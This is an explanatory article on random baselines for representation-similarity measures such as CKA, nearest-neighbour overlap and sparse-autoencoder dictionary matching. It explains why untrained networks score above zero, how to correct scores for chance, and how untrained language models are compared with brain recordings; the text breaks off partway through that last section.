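# Random baselines for representation similarity: why untrained networks score above zero and how to correct for it

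## What similarity scores measure and what a random baseline is

A neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next. Representation similarity measures how alike two networks' activations are when both process the same inputs. Machine-learning researchers use it to find out whether separate training runs learn similar representations, and neuroscientists use it to compare networks with brains. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, use related scores, often to check whether two analyses of one model found the same features.

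A similarity score is usually a single number between 0 and 1. Scores near 1 are easy to interpret, but lower scores are not, because untrained networks often score well above 0 against each other, and so do sets of random vectors. A reported 0.6 might therefore be a large effect or no effect. To tell which, a researcher has to repeat the measurement on a version with the learning removed. That second score is a random baseline, and the main difficulty is deciding exactly what to remove.

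### Comparing two layers

A network layer with d units produces d numbers for each input. For n inputs, these numbers form a matrix X with n rows and d columns. This matrix is the layer's representation of those inputs, and d is the layer's width. A layer in a second network, given the same inputs in the same order, produces a matrix Y with n rows and a possibly different width.

Comparing two networks column by column, unit 17 against unit 17, doesn't work because a unit's position in a layer doesn't determine its role. If you swap two units in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same function. Training starts from randomly drawn weights, and a number called the seed fixes that draw along with other random choices, such as the order of the data. Two runs with different seeds can therefore put the same detector in different columns,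 or spread it across several.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, got around this by comparing inputs first and networks second. Within each network, take the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives an n-by-n table of how similar the network makes each input to each other input, and the two tables have the same shape whatever the widths. Then compare the tables. With the mean of each column subtracted beforehand, the score is linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA:

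CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score equals the cosine of the angle between XXᵀ and YYᵀ when each table is written out as one long vector.

Rotating the activations, or multiplying them all by one constant, leaves CKA unchanged. Reordering the units is an orthogonal transformation, like a rotation, so it doesn't change CKA either. Stretching some directions more than others does change CKA, by design. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score unaffected by every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between any two full-rank representations whose width is at least n, the number of examples. They also took ten image networks that differed only in their starting weights and tested whether each layer of one network was most similar to the layer in the same position in another. Linear CKA picked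 the right layer 99.3% of the time, while variants of canonical correlation analysis, an older technique, never got above 15.1%.

A weakness of CKA is that a few large directions of variation dominate it. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT, smallest first. They had to delete 97% of the components before CKA showed a larger difference than it shows between two training seeds. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier using that layer had dropped from 80% to 63%, on a task where guessing gives 50%. A high CKA is therefore good evidence that two networks arrange the inputs in broadly similar ways, but fairly weak evidence that they match in finer detail.

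The mutual nearest-neighbour score, mKNN, works at the other end. For each input i, list its k nearest neighbours in X and its k nearest in Y, count the overlap, divide by k, and average over inputs:

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

The neighbour-based score depends only on which items are in each list, not on their exact distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that distorting all the distances without changing their order leaves every neighbour list intact but can still lower CKA. So the two scores can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of networks without either being wrong.

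### Comparing two dictionaries

Single units tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes raw activations hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that represents these activations in a form meant to be easier to interpret. Its encoder turns an activation vector x of d numbers into m numbers, f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where m is usually much larger than d and σ is a function that sets most of them to zero. Its decoder reconstructs x as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f), the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number or size of active entries. The TopK variant keeps a fixed number of the largest entries and discards the rest. Each of the m entries is called a latent, or feature. Each latent has its own column of W_dec, a direction that the decoder adds in whenever the latent is active. Together, the m directions form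 the decoder dictionary. A latent may stand for something a person could name. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes one that responds to adverbs of frequency such as "often".

Train two SAEs from different seeds and the ordering problem returns, because latents have no inherent order either. Any comparison has to begin by pairing them up, and there is more than one way to do that. Take two dictionaries of three directions each, all of length 1:

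- A: a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1)
- B: b₁ = (1, 0, 0), b₂ = (0, 1, 0), b₃ = (0, 0.6, 0.8)

Their cosine similarities are:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| a₂ | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| a₃ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

**Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS)** averages the best match in each row. Here that is (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.80)/3 = 0.87, where b₁ is the best match in two rows and b₂ in none. The measure goes back to Conjecture's 2022 interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which tested whether an SAE recovered the known directions used to build artificial data. Unused learned directions hardly matter for that test, but they matter more when both dictionaries are learned. The result also depends on which dictionary the search starts from, as *Group-SAE* (2024) warns. Starting from B, the best matches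 are 1.00, 0.60 and 0.80, and the MMCS is 0.80.

**Pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC)** forbids reuse. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, define it for two dictionaries of m directions as the highest average absolute cosine that any one-to-one pairing π can reach:

PW-MCC = (1/m) max_π Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|

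The Hungarian algorithm is a standard way to find the best pairing. In the example, it pairs a₁ with b₁, a₂ with b₂ and a₃ with b₃, for an average similarity of (1.00 + 0.60 + 0.80)/3 = 0.80.

**Shared fraction** is the fraction of latents whose match has a cosine similarity above a fixed threshold, often 0.7. Under the one-to-one pairing, two of the three latents pass, so the shared fraction is 0.67. If matches may repeat, all three pass and it is 1.00.

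Published work uses both of the conventions behind that last discrepancy, so "shared at 0.7" can mean quite different things in two papers. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared only if the encoder weights and the decoder weights, matched separately, both lead to the same counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same threshold to decoder directions alone and allows reuse, but labels a feature stable only if it has a match in every other seed. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a loose and a strict version side by side, which seems the better practice.

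The shared fraction also changes abruptly at its threshold. Two dictionaries whose three best matches all score 0.69 would get 0.69 on both averages but a shared fraction of 0. Replacing b₃ with its negative leaves PW-MCC at 0.80, because it uses absolute values, but lowers MMCS from A to 0.60 if it is computed with signed cosines, as Conjecture did. Song and colleagues allow sign flips because flipping both a direction and its coefficient leaves the rebuilt vector unchanged. But in an SAE whose latents cannot go negative, a flipped direction is arguably a different feature.

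The choice between best match and one-to-one match can make little difference in practice. Paulo and Belrose compared the two on their own trained SAEs and found the same value for the vast majority of latents.

### Chance, and structure that nobody had to learn

There are two quite different reasons why a score comes out above zero when no learning lies behind it.

One source of nonzero scores is chance. The numerator of CKA is a sum of squares, so accidental correlations can only increase it. Suppose X and Y hold independent standard Gaussian noise, both of width d. The numerator then averages about nd² and the denominator about n²d + nd², so CKA is near d/(n + d). With a width of 1,000, pure noise scores about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs and about 0.09 on 10,000. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) derives the same dependence on d/n to leading order.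 Real activations concentrate in fewer than d directions, so they tend to behave like noise of a smaller width, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. The chance score for mKNN is lower and does not depend on width. A random list of k neighbours out of n − 1 candidates shares, on average, a fraction k/(n − 1) of its entries with a fixed list, which is just under 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024.

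Selecting the best match also raises scores by chance. Researchers often do not know which layers correspond, so they score every pair and report the highest. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 24-layer model gives 288 pairs, and the highest of 288 noisy scores is above their average even if no two layers are related. MMCS similarly takes each latent's best match in a dictionary of thousands, which is why random dictionaries score above zero on it.

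The other reason is that the inputs and the architecture create real similarity without any learning. Two nearly identical photographs produce nearly identical activations in almost any network, so two networks given the same photographs will represent the same ones as similar. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) measured a CKA of 0.99 between two random networks in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. Architecture adds to the similarity because a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image, whether or not it has been trained.

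Shared starting weights are the least visible source. Archetypal SAEs, which confine each dictionary direction to the region that the data points span, looked unusually stable from run to run. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) traces this stability to starting every run from the same cluster centres. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, the mismatch between runs (lower is better) was 0.433 for ordinary SAEs with random starts and 0.243 for archetypal ones. Ordinary SAEs that started from the same cluster centres, without the archetypal constraint, got 0.068. Shared starts may also affect Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, and they suspect that this helped another group's features match so well across adjacent layers.

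Using more inputs reduces the similarity that arises by chance in small samples. Similarity that comes from structure that was not learned would remain even with infinitely many inputs. It is real similarity, but training did not produce it.

### Three baselines

| Baseline | What the researcher randomises | What stays in place | Hypothesis under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary | Every direction in both dictionaries | Number of directions, number of dimensions | Learned directions match no better than random ones |
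| Shuffled | Which row of Y goes with which row of X | Each representation taken by itself | The two representations are unrelated |
| Untrained model | The network's weights | Inputs, architecture, method of analysis | Training added nothing to the score |

The random-dictionary baseline takes the least compute. *PhysSAE* (2026), on SAEs for networks that solve physics equations, matches the entries of dictionaries from different seeds one to one, then does the same with two Gaussian dictionaries of equal size. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) compares the cosines within a trained dictionary with those among an equal number of random normal vectors. This null hypothesis is perhaps too easy to reject, because Gaussian vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, while activations heavily favour some directions. Two dictionaries that both concentrate in those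 directions will beat the baseline even if they share no recognisable features. The baseline also doesn't account for similarity caused by shared starting weights, because its random dictionaries are drawn independently.

A shuffled baseline is the set of scores obtained by keeping X fixed and repeatedly putting the rows of Y in random order. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) does this 1,000 times for CKA between a sender network and a receiver network, and reports the mean and spread of the shuffled scores. To get a p-value, it adds one to the number of shuffled scores at or above the real score and divides the total by 1,001. Shuffling preserves the widths and favoured directions of both matrices, so the baseline accounts for similarity that arises by chance in a finite sample, without assuming that the representations are Gaussian. If the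 reported score is a maximum over layers, each shuffled score must be a maximum over the same layers. Gröger and colleagues apply each permutation to all layers of a model, take the highest score, and build the baseline from these maxima. They found that correcting each layer pair separately left the maximum inflated. Shuffling assumes that inputs are interchangeable, which is false when they come in groups, such as several frames from one video.

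Shuffling cannot separate learned from unlearned similarity. It removes the effect of shared inputs along with any effect of training, so two untrained networks that process the same photographs can easily pass the test.

The control for that question is an untrained model with the same architecture and fresh random weights, given the same inputs and put through the same analysis. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) brought this idea to interpretability in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. Plain gradient maps did, so they passed the test. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Adebayo and colleagues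 noted that a map that survives randomisation may still carry information about the architecture, but not about what the network learned. The same interpretation applies to similarity scores. An untrained-model baseline is usually the most demanding of the three, but its activations can be spread over more or fewer directions than the trained model's, so the share of its score due to pure chance need not be the same.

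### Correcting a score for its baseline

Once there is a baseline, the chance-corrected score is

(observed − baseline) / (maximum − baseline)

The corrected score is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a result at the baseline, and negative for a result below it. With an observed score of 0.60, a baseline of 0.20 and a maximum of 1, the corrected score is 0.40/0.80 = 0.50, so the result is halfway between the baseline and the maximum. Papers also report the difference between the observed score and the baseline, or their ratio, and the three measures can make the same result look very different.

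| Observed | Baseline | Difference | Ratio | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 4.0 | 0.03 |

The ratio of a score to its random baseline is more misleading than the difference between them. Two networks that share only 4% of their neighbours score four times chance if the baseline is 1%, but with a baseline of 0.80, even a perfect score of 1 is only 1.25 times chance. The difference also shrinks as the baseline rises, because the score has less room to exceed it.

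Dividing by 1 minus the baseline makes the corrected score sensitive to small errors when the baseline is close to 1. In the middle row, an error of 0.02 in the baseline moves the corrected score from 0.50 to as low as 0.44 or as high as 0.55. If two SAEs start from identical weights, their dictionaries score 1 against each other before training, and using that score as the baseline makes the formula divide by zero. A corrected score of 0.50 also doesn't mean that training produced half of the similarity, because the learned and unlearned parts may not sum to the total. Reporting the observed score and the baseline next to the corrected score lets readers judge for themselves.

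Gröger and colleagues use a stricter variant that subtracts a high quantile of the shuffled scores, typically the 95th percentile, instead of their average, and sets negative results to zero. If the shuffled scores average 0.20 and their 95th percentile is 0.24, an observed score of 0.23 becomes about 0.04 under the ordinary formula and 0 under theirs. A positive result therefore also indicates that the observed score is statistically significant.

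Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, credit the formula to a 1985 paper by Hubert and Arabie on comparing two ways of sorting the same items into groups. The Rand index counts the pairs of items that are together in both groupings or apart in both. When there are many small groups, most pairs are apart in both groupings even if the groupings are random. The adjusted Rand index subtracts this chance agreement with the formula above. The usual adjustment shuffles items among groups of fixed sizes. Gates and Ahn showed that other reasonable definitions of a random grouping, such as fixing only the number of groups, give different expected values, and that changing the definition can change which pair of groupings counts as the most similar.

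## Untrained image networks compared with each other

Cui and colleagues measured a raw CKA of 0.99 between two random networks in a small demonstration. They used 20 photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, and ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network for classifying images. They made each random network by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every weight of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, with different noise for each. Then they compared the first layers of the two networks. The same comparison between the ImageNet network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10 gave a lower score, 0.95, even though those two networks have real features in common.

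Some of the 0.99 is likely to be small-sample bias. The first layer produces thousands of activations per image, and with 20 inputs and a width of 10,000, the pure-noise formula d/(n + d) already gives 0.998. The effective width of real activations is smaller, so their chance score must be lower. The noisy networks also share the same trained weights underneath the noise, unlike fresh initialisations, but this probably matters little because most weights in a trained ResNet are far smaller than 1.

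Cui and colleagues attribute the high score to similarities among the input images, which carry over into both networks. Input similarity is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate. It also affects representational similarity analysis (RSA), an older method from neuroscience that builds a table of distances between inputs for each network and correlates the two tables.

### Why random layers agree

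A short calculation explains the agreement and shows when to expect it. Take two inputs x and y of length 1, with cosine similarity r. A random linear layer of width d multiplies each by a matrix W whose entries are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The dot product of the two outputs is

(Wx)·(Wy) = Σₖ (wₖ·x)(wₖ·y)

where wₖ is row k of W. Products of two different weights average to zero and the square of a single weight averages to 1/d, so each of the d terms averages r/d and the sum averages r. A random linear layer therefore preserves dot products on average. The standard deviation around that average is √((1 + r²)/d), which for nearly unrelated inputs is about 0.03 at a width of 1,000 and 0.01 at 10,000.

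Most networks then apply a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Let u and v be one unit's values for x and y before the ReLU, rescaled to variance 1. They are Gaussian with correlation r, and the average similarity after the ReLU is

g(r) = E[2 · max(u, 0) · max(v, 0)]

where the factor 2 makes g(1) equal to 1. The way to solve this is to differentiate with respect to r. For Gaussian variables, that replaces each ReLU with its slope, which is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise, so g′(r) is twice the probability that x and y both activate the unit. If the angle between two vectors is θ, a random weight vector has a positive dot product with both of them with probability (π − θ)/2π. Since θ = arccos r, this gives g′(r) = (π − arccos r)/π. Opposite inputs never activate the same unit, so g(−1) = 0, and integrating from there gives

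g(r) = [√(1 − r²) + r(π − arccos r)] / π

Cho and Saul published this function in 2009 as one of a family they called arc-cosine kernels, a kernel being a function that gives the similarity of two inputs. The weights do not appear in it, so every seed leads to the same values. In a deeper network, each further random layer applies g to the result of the layer before:

| Random ReLU layers | Unrelated inputs | Inputs with cosine 0.5 | Identical inputs |
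|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, extended the calculation to a broad family of architectures, including convolutional networks, where the number of channels takes the place of width. They also proved that a random ReLU network brings the similarity of two inputs within ε of its limit, with probability at least 1 − δ, if its width is proportional to depth² · log(s/δ)/ε². Here s is the number of nodes in the architecture's basic plan, and ε is small compared with 1/depth. In this bound, halving the error requires four times the width, and doubling the depth requires about the same increase. Lee and colleagues reached the same limit in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2018), using a similar layer-by-layer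 recursion to calculate the covariance of an infinitely wide random network's outputs.

Two wide untrained networks with unrelated weights therefore have nearly the same table of similarities, and CKA compares those tables. Suppose each network's table is the limiting table plus independent random error. Let S be the mean square of the limiting table's entries after centering, and v the variance of the error. With many inputs, CKA is about S/(S + v). If the cosines between inputs vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, S is 0.01. A random linear layer of width 1,000 has v near 0.001, which gives a CKA of 0.91, and a width of 10,000 gives 0.99.

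A deep, narrow untrained network should score lower than a shallow, wide one. The table above shows all the similarities between inputs moving towards 1 as layers are added, and Daniely and colleagues showed that a fully connected network's kernel becomes degenerate at great depth for any non-linear activation function. CKA ignores a constant offset and a change of scale, so this convergence alone does not lower the score. But each layer also adds random error, which grows relative to the shrinking differences between inputs. The untrained baseline for CKA therefore has no single value and has to be computed with the same architecture, layer, width and inputs as the comparison it corrects.

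### Regressing out the inputs

Cui and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no untrained network. It goes like this:

1. Compute the similarity table K⁰ of the raw inputs, using dot products of their pixel values.
2. For each layer's table K, find the number α that makes K − αK⁰ as small as possible in squared error. This is ordinary regression through the origin, with one data point per pair of inputs: α = ⟨K⁰, K⟩/⟨K⁰, K⁰⟩, where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two tables entry by entry and adds up the results.
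3. Subtract αK⁰ from K, which leaves the part of the layer's table that input similarity does not explain.
4. Set any negative eigenvalues of the remainder to zero and rescale it, because a genuine table of dot products has none and CKA requires one.
5. Compute CKA between the two corrected tables.

The result is deconfounded CKA (dCKA). For RSA, the procedure uses distances, skips the fourth step and ends with a rank correlation. Both corrected scores still don't change under rotation or overall rescaling.

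On the 20 photographs, deconfounding reversed the order of the two pairs. The random pair's score fell from 0.99 to 0.43, and the fine-tuned pair's from 0.95 to 0.72. Applying the chance-correction formula to the raw scores, with the random pair as the baseline, gives (0.95 − 0.99)/(1 − 0.99) = −4, which is too sensitive to rounding to be meaningful. The deconfounded scores give a usable value of (0.72 − 0.43)/(1 − 0.43) = 0.51.

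But 0.43 is still well above zero, and the kernel formula suggests why. For small r,

g(r) = 1/π + r/2 + r²/2π + r⁴/24π + …

Centering removes the constant term, and the regression removes roughly the term in r, because that term is proportional to the input table. The squared and higher terms remain, and they are the same in every wide random network. If two untrained networks were wide enough, their corrected tables would therefore also be identical, and dCKA would be 1. Cui and colleagues tested whether a straight-line fit is adequate by adding higher powers of input similarity to the regression for a pretrained ResNet-18. The fit hardly improved, except slightly in the deepest layers. The leftover curvature is therefore small compared with the whole table, but it may not be small compared with what remains after the subtraction, which is all that dCKA uses. So dCKA has a lower untrained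 baseline than CKA, but its scores still need to be compared with that baseline.

The correction can also remove real signal. Suppose two networks both learn that a blue background suggests a ship. Images with blue backgrounds already have similar pixels, so the regression removes much of this learned grouping along with the similarity that any random layer passes on. The drop from 0.95 to 0.72 for the fine-tuned pair may include both, and the method can't separate them. An untrained-model baseline leaves the learned part in the score but doesn't show which part it is.

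A larger experiment tested whether the corrected score can pick out trained networks. Cui and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and compared each with the ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 test images. They also built 50 random networks, either by adding very large Gaussian noise to the ImageNet weights or by shuffling the weights within each layer, and scored all pairs of those. A trained pair counted as detected if its score was above the upper end of the random pairs' 95% interval. The percentages of trained pairs detected were:

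| Block of layers | CKA, noise baseline | CKA, shuffled-weight baseline | dCKA, noise baseline | dCKA, shuffled-weight baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 28 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, raw CKA detects every trained pair or none of them, depending on how the researcher randomised the weights. Shuffling preserves the sizes of a layer's weights but large noise does not, so the two procedures produce quite different random networks. Deconfounding makes the choice of procedure irrelevant in the first four blocks. It hardly helps in later blocks, and in the last three the trained pairs scored far below the random ones on both measures.

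Cui and colleagues attribute this to the different classes in ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which require the networks to have different high-level features. They also tried regressing out the previous layer's table instead of the input's. This raised detection in block 5 from 4% to 78% against shuffled weights but lowered it in block 4 from 100% to 42% against noise. They caution that this variant removes the contribution of all earlier layers.

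The correction helps most when a study compares scores obtained on different inputs, because each set of inputs has its own similarity structure and therefore its own inflation. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian sentences, then tested whether the models tuned on languages further from English were less similar to the original. The rank correlation between similarity to the original and closeness to English was −0.36 with CKA and 0.92 with dCKA. In a similar test on image networks fine-tuned on photographs, clip art, sketches and quick doodles, the correlation rose from 0.80 with CKA to 0.90 with dCKA.

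When the inputs stay fixed, the inflation varies less, so correcting for it helps less. Cui and colleagues also computed similarities between CIFAR-10 networks on the ordinary test images and checked how well they predicted differences in accuracy on corrupted images. The correction raised the average correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) uses dCKA instead of CKA because random networks get inflated CKA scores. It still reports almost identical representations in the models' initial layers, with similarity that falls in later layers. The early layers may match after the regression because they learned the same features, or because they share the squared and higher terms common to all wide random layers. Distinguishing these explanations would require applying the same procedure to a pair of untrained networks.

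### Trained networks against untrained ones

Researchers also compare a trained network with an untrained one, which measures how far training has moved the representation. The untrained baseline for two trained networks is instead the score of two untrained networks against each other. A low trained-to-untrained score doesn't imply a low baseline, because two untrained networks can agree almost perfectly and training can then move both to a new arrangement on which they agree just as closely.

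Kornblith and colleagues compared ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, ten trained on CIFAR-100, and a set of untrained networks. In the early layers, the networks trained on the two datasets were similar to each other and much less similar to the untrained ones. They concluded that these representations require training. The comparison supports this because similarity inherited from the inputs would also have raised the scores against untrained networks.

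They also found that wider trained networks are more similar to each other, with CKA approaching 1 at smaller widths in the early layers. The kernel calculation predicts the same pattern for untrained networks, because width brings every random network closer to the same limit and early layers need less width to approach it. To credit the trend to learning, one would have to show that the gap between trained and untrained pairs also grows with width.

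Even the score between a trained and an untrained network can be close to 1. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data, long after it labelled nearly every training image correctly. They measured CKA between each layer and its own earlier and later versions, using 2,048 test images in batches of 512. Late in training, the first layer had a CKA of nearly 1 with its untrained version, higher than with its version from the middle of training, when the network did best on new images.

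This happened only in sufficiently wide convolutional networks trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient of each weight separately. It did not happen with plain gradient descent, in vision transformers, or in ResNets half or two-thirds as wide. Changing an Adam setting so that the rescaling had almost no effect also made it disappear.

Sharon and Dar found that the late first layer was almost as similar to another random initialisation, which had played no part in the training, as to its own, so the similarity does not show that the layer returned to its starting weights. The kernel argument explains this well. All wide random first layers have nearly the same similarity table, so a layer that resembles one of them resembles them all. The late first layer probably resembles them because it also roughly preserves the similarities between input images.

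For the same reason, the result is weaker evidence about the layer's filters than Sharon and Dar suggest. Two layers with rather different filters can preserve the same input similarities. Sharon and Dar present the result as disproving the generality of a claim by Chowers and Weiss (2023), who found that training gives first-layer filters a characteristic energy spectrum, very different from the random one.

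Sharon and Dar also fitted a simple linear classifier to the first layer's activations at many points in training. They then measured how often classifiers from two different times gave the same label to points from 500 planes through the space of images. This agreement varied over a much wider range than CKA. Late in training, agreement with the untrained layer rose temporarily, but by the end the layer could differ from its untrained version again. The layer had therefore changed in ways that mattered for classification, even though CKA was near 1.

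Other studies report lower figures. Sharon and Dar put Kornblith and colleagues' CKA between trained and untrained networks at slightly above 0.8 for the first layer of a ten-layer network. They describe the similarities in an earlier study, Hermann and Lampinen's *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), as moderate or even quite low. That study used synthetic images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. It trained the image networks AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name one of the three attributes and ignore the others, and measured similarity in the upper layers with RSA. Sharon and Dar point to the different similarity measures, but the layers also differ, and a first layer has had much less opportunity to depart from its input.

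Hermann and Lampinen also scored untrained networks against each other, which is the baseline that matters for trained pairs:

| Pair of networks | RSA similarity | Chance-corrected, with the untrained pair as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Both untrained | 0.619 | 0 |
| Both trained on shape | 0.624 | 0.01 |
| Both trained on texture | 0.408 | −0.55 |

The score of 0.624 for networks trained on shape is only negligibly higher than the score for the untrained pair, which is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.70. It is therefore weak evidence that training on shape leads networks to a common representation. Networks trained on texture were clearly less alike than untrained networks, even though they had learned their task and a linear classifier could read the texture off their activations with high accuracy. Training can therefore have an effect even when the corrected score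 is at or below zero. It may have replaced a similarity inherited from the inputs with solutions that vary more from run to run.

Hermann and Lampinen found that two networks trained on different attributes were less similar to each other than to an untrained network. Their other measurements show how this can happen. Untrained networks already contain a lot of usable information. A linear classifier applied to the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified colour perfectly. On a separate set of images, in which small copies of one letter form the outline of another, it identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by guessing. Training made the target attribute easier to read and the others harder, so two networks trained on different attributes each lost some of what they had shared at the start.

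*On the Internal Representations of Graph Metanetworks* (2025) also finds high scores across seeds for fully connected and convolutional networks. The average CKA between networks with different random initialisations stays between 0.9 and 1 in every layer throughout training. If a score is about as high early in training as at the end, its final value is little evidence of what the networks learned.

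Graph metanetworks, which take another network's weights as input as a graph, score much lower. The suggested reason is that they have an extra stage that expands each single-number feature into many dimensions through several random linear layers. Their accuracy was no more variable, so these networks reached similar performance with less similar representations. An untrained baseline of 0.9 or more is common, but it can't be assumed for a new architecture.

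### Seed differences and layer differences

A measure can score unrelated networks too high, but it can also exaggerate the differences between networks. Ding and colleagues tested for this exaggeration on five pairs of BERT language models. The two models in each pair differed only in their training seed. They computed the distance from each layer of one model to every layer of both models. If unimportant randomness doesn't affect a measure, layer 7 of one model should be closer to layer 7 of the other than to distant layers of its own model.

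Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) failed the test. It finds the pair of directions, one in each representation, whose activations correlate most strongly, then the next such pair, and so on, and averages the correlations. Ding and colleagues used a version that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the representation. Even with this weighting, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of a model with a different seed than from any layer of its own model.

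CKA did better and distinguished the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other and measures the remaining difference, separated layers that were at least four or five apart. Ding and colleagues suggest that CCA fails because it ignores how much a representation varies along each direction. Random starting weights add noise mostly to unimportant directions with little variation, and CCA may count those directions too heavily.

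Passing this test is not evidence that the measure detects learning. In the wide limit, layer 3 of one untrained network has the same similarity table as layer 3 of another, and a slightly different table from layer 4. Wide enough untrained networks would therefore pass both this test and the layer-matching check on which Kornblith and colleagues' CKA scored 99.3%. Both tests show that a measure can identify a layer's depth despite differences between seeds, but depth affects the similarity table even before training. Researchers who want to attribute a layer-by-layer match to learning should also run the match on untrained copies.

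Ding and colleagues also found that some seed variation reflects real differences in behavior. They compared 100 BERT models that started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. On sentence pairs in which shared words suggest the wrong answer, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. CCA distances correlated with these differences better than CKA did, with rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.46, even though the activations came from ordinary sentences rather than the misleading pairs. For 100 small ResNets trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, neither CKA nor Procrustes distance predicted well which networks would perform differently on corrupted images, with average correlations of 0.04 and 0.06.

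## Untrained networks as predictors of brain activity

Untrained networks also predict brain activity surprisingly well. In the earlier cases, untrained networks' scores were treated as a baseline to subtract, but some researchers take these scores as a finding about the brain. If a network with random weights predicts how people's brains respond to a sentence, its architecture may resemble the brain in a way that matters for language, or the network and the recordings may both reflect something trivial, such as the sentence's length.

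### From activations to a score

Most of these studies use regression instead of CKA. Volunteers read or hear n pieces of text while a scanner or a set of electrodes records their brain activity, and the network processes the same text. One layer's activations form the matrix X, and the responses at one recording site form a list y of n numbers. A linear regression finds weights w that bring Xw close to y on part of the data, so the weights are fitted to brain data even when the network is untrained. The researcher applies these weights to the held-out texts and correlates the predictions with the recorded responses. The average correlation over all sites is the predictivity score.

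Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would score below 1. Researchers therefore estimate a ceiling, often from how well other participants' recordings predict one participant's, and divide the model's score by it. If the ceiling is 0.32, a correlation of 0.16 becomes 50%.

A layer often has more units than there are texts, and plain regression can then fit the training data exactly. Ridge regression limits this by minimising ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖². Its prediction for a new text with activations x is

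ŷ = Σᵢ cᵢ (xᵢ · x), with c = (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹ y

where the sum runs over the training texts. The network affects the prediction only through dot products between texts, which also make up the tables that CKA compares. It predicts a site well if texts that it represents as similar evoke similar responses there. Random layers roughly preserve the similarities of their inputs, so an untrained network can do this whenever the brain responds to something that is easy to read off the raw text.

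### The case for architecture

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) scored 43 language models on three datasets of brain recordings. In Pereira2018, participants read short passages one sentence at a time during functional MRI (fMRI), which measures blood oxygenation. In Fedorenko2016, electrodes on the brain's surface recorded activity while participants read separate sentences word by word. In Blank2014, participants listened to five-minute stories during fMRI. All the recordings came from areas that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words.

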